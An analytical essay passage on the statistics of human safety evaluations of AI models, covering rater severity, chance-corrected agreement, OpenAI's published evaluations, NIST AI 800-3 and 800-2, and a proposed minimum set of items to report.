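Two of OpenAI's human evaluations show how much a reader can learn about the raters from the main published account:

| | Safe-completions | Sensitive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 2,000 prompts, with a response from each model | More than 1,800 responses |
| Total number of raters | Not given | Not given |
| Raters per response | 3 to 5 | Not given |
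| Overlap | Each reviewer saw both models' responses to a prompt | Not given |
| Agreement | Not given | 71% to 77% |
| Severity adjustment | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The safe-completions evaluation is well designed for comparing models, but its absolute scores are less reliable. If the responses were broadly similar, a rater pool half a logit stricter would have given GPT-5 Thinking a violation rate of about 15%, the rate o3 received, instead of 10%.

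It is also unclear whose standard the scores represent. Yuan and colleagues say the judgments reflect the general public's view of safety, because reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. But they recruited people with a strong record on knowledge-worker tasks, who may be stricter or more lenient than the public. Having a small representative sample of the public judge some of the same responses would have shown how large the difference was.

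In the work on sensitive conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists compared a new GPT-5 model with earlier ones. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project, but some may only have written ideal answers or given advice.

OpenAI reported 71% to 77% agreement between clinicians, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often they chose "undesirable". If each clinician chose it for half the responses, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each chose it for a fifth of them, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28, which is little better than chance. Clinicians can disagree a great deal about such responses, as the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did.

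The percentage reduction also depends on how severe the clinicians are, even if the same clinicians judged both models. Suppose a clinician of average severity considers 40% of the old model's responses undesirable and 20% of the new one's, a reduction of 50%. For a clinician one logit stricter, the figures would be about 64% and 40%, a reduction of 37%. OpenAI's announcement gives the reductions without the underlying rates, so nobody can compare the clinicians' results with a release limit.

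Automated benchmarks have a similar gap. None of the 13 that Messing surveyed separates out the variation due to prompt wording, temperature or interactions, though a few report the error from sampling questions or comparisons.

### What the testing Standards and NIST ask for

The main American guidance on educational testing is *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. *Joint Standards Revision Survey* describes work on a new edition. Under the Standards, precision should increase with the consequences of a decision, especially if the decision is hard to reverse. Less precision may be enough when other evidence supports the decision or a mistake is easy to correct.

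Where a test has a cut score, the Standards call for the standard error near that score and an estimate of how many people would get the same verdict if they took the test again. A safety team can similarly estimate how often two separate evaluations of a model would give the same verdict. With ten raters, a 3% pass mark and a true rate of 2%, they would agree about 88% of the time. Agreement would fall to about 80% at a true rate of 4%, and to only 50% at exactly 3%. Reusing the same raters would make the two verdicts agree more often without making them more accurate.

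When scoring involves judgment, the Standards distinguish consistency between raters scoring the same work from consistency when different raters score new work. Agreement between safety raters shows only the first, but a release decision depends on the second.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3 in February 2026. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the report, centers on the distinction between benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. A release decision normally needs generalized accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without doing so in generalized accuracy. NIST asks evaluators to state which one they mean, use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

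NIST demonstrates the approach by fitting generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models belong to the same broad family as the Rasch model and estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's capability. They gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions.

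The mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two tasks where the language models averaged about 83%, NIST found that they answered individual questions more consistently on one task than on the other. This difference matters for safety because a 2% violation rate may mean that a model always fails on 2% of prompts, or that it fails on every prompt 2% of the time. In the second case, anyone who repeats a dangerous request 35 times has about an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

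AI 800-3 covers benchmarks whose answers are correct or incorrect, so a team using human ratings of harm would have to add terms for the raters. NIST opened a separate draft, AI 800-2, for comment until March 31, 2026, but it covers only automated benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, AI 800-2 recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing results beyond what the benchmark covers.

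### The minimum to report

No single coefficient can show that a human safety evaluation is good enough for a release decision. A reader needs at least the following to judge whether it is:

- The limit, what counts as a violation and whose judgment the rate should represent. The report should also state whether the limit applies to a rater of average severity or to the average of all raters.
- How the team chose the prompts, and how many prompts, responses and ratings there were.
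- How many raters took part, how the team recruited them, how many judged each response and which responses they had in common.
- Agreement between raters, with a chance-corrected statistic and the share of responses they flagged.
- The spread of rater severities, the violation rate before and after any adjustment, and the standard that the adjustment used.
- An interval for the violation rate that includes uncertainty from both raters and prompts.
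- The chances of wrongly passing a model somewhat over the limit and wrongly failing one somewhat under it, with the costs that led to the pass mark.
- Separate results for each serious kind of harm and each way the developer will deploy the model.
- The number of possible catastrophic responses that any rater flagged, what a specialist concluded about each and, if there were none, the highest rate that the data cannot rule out.
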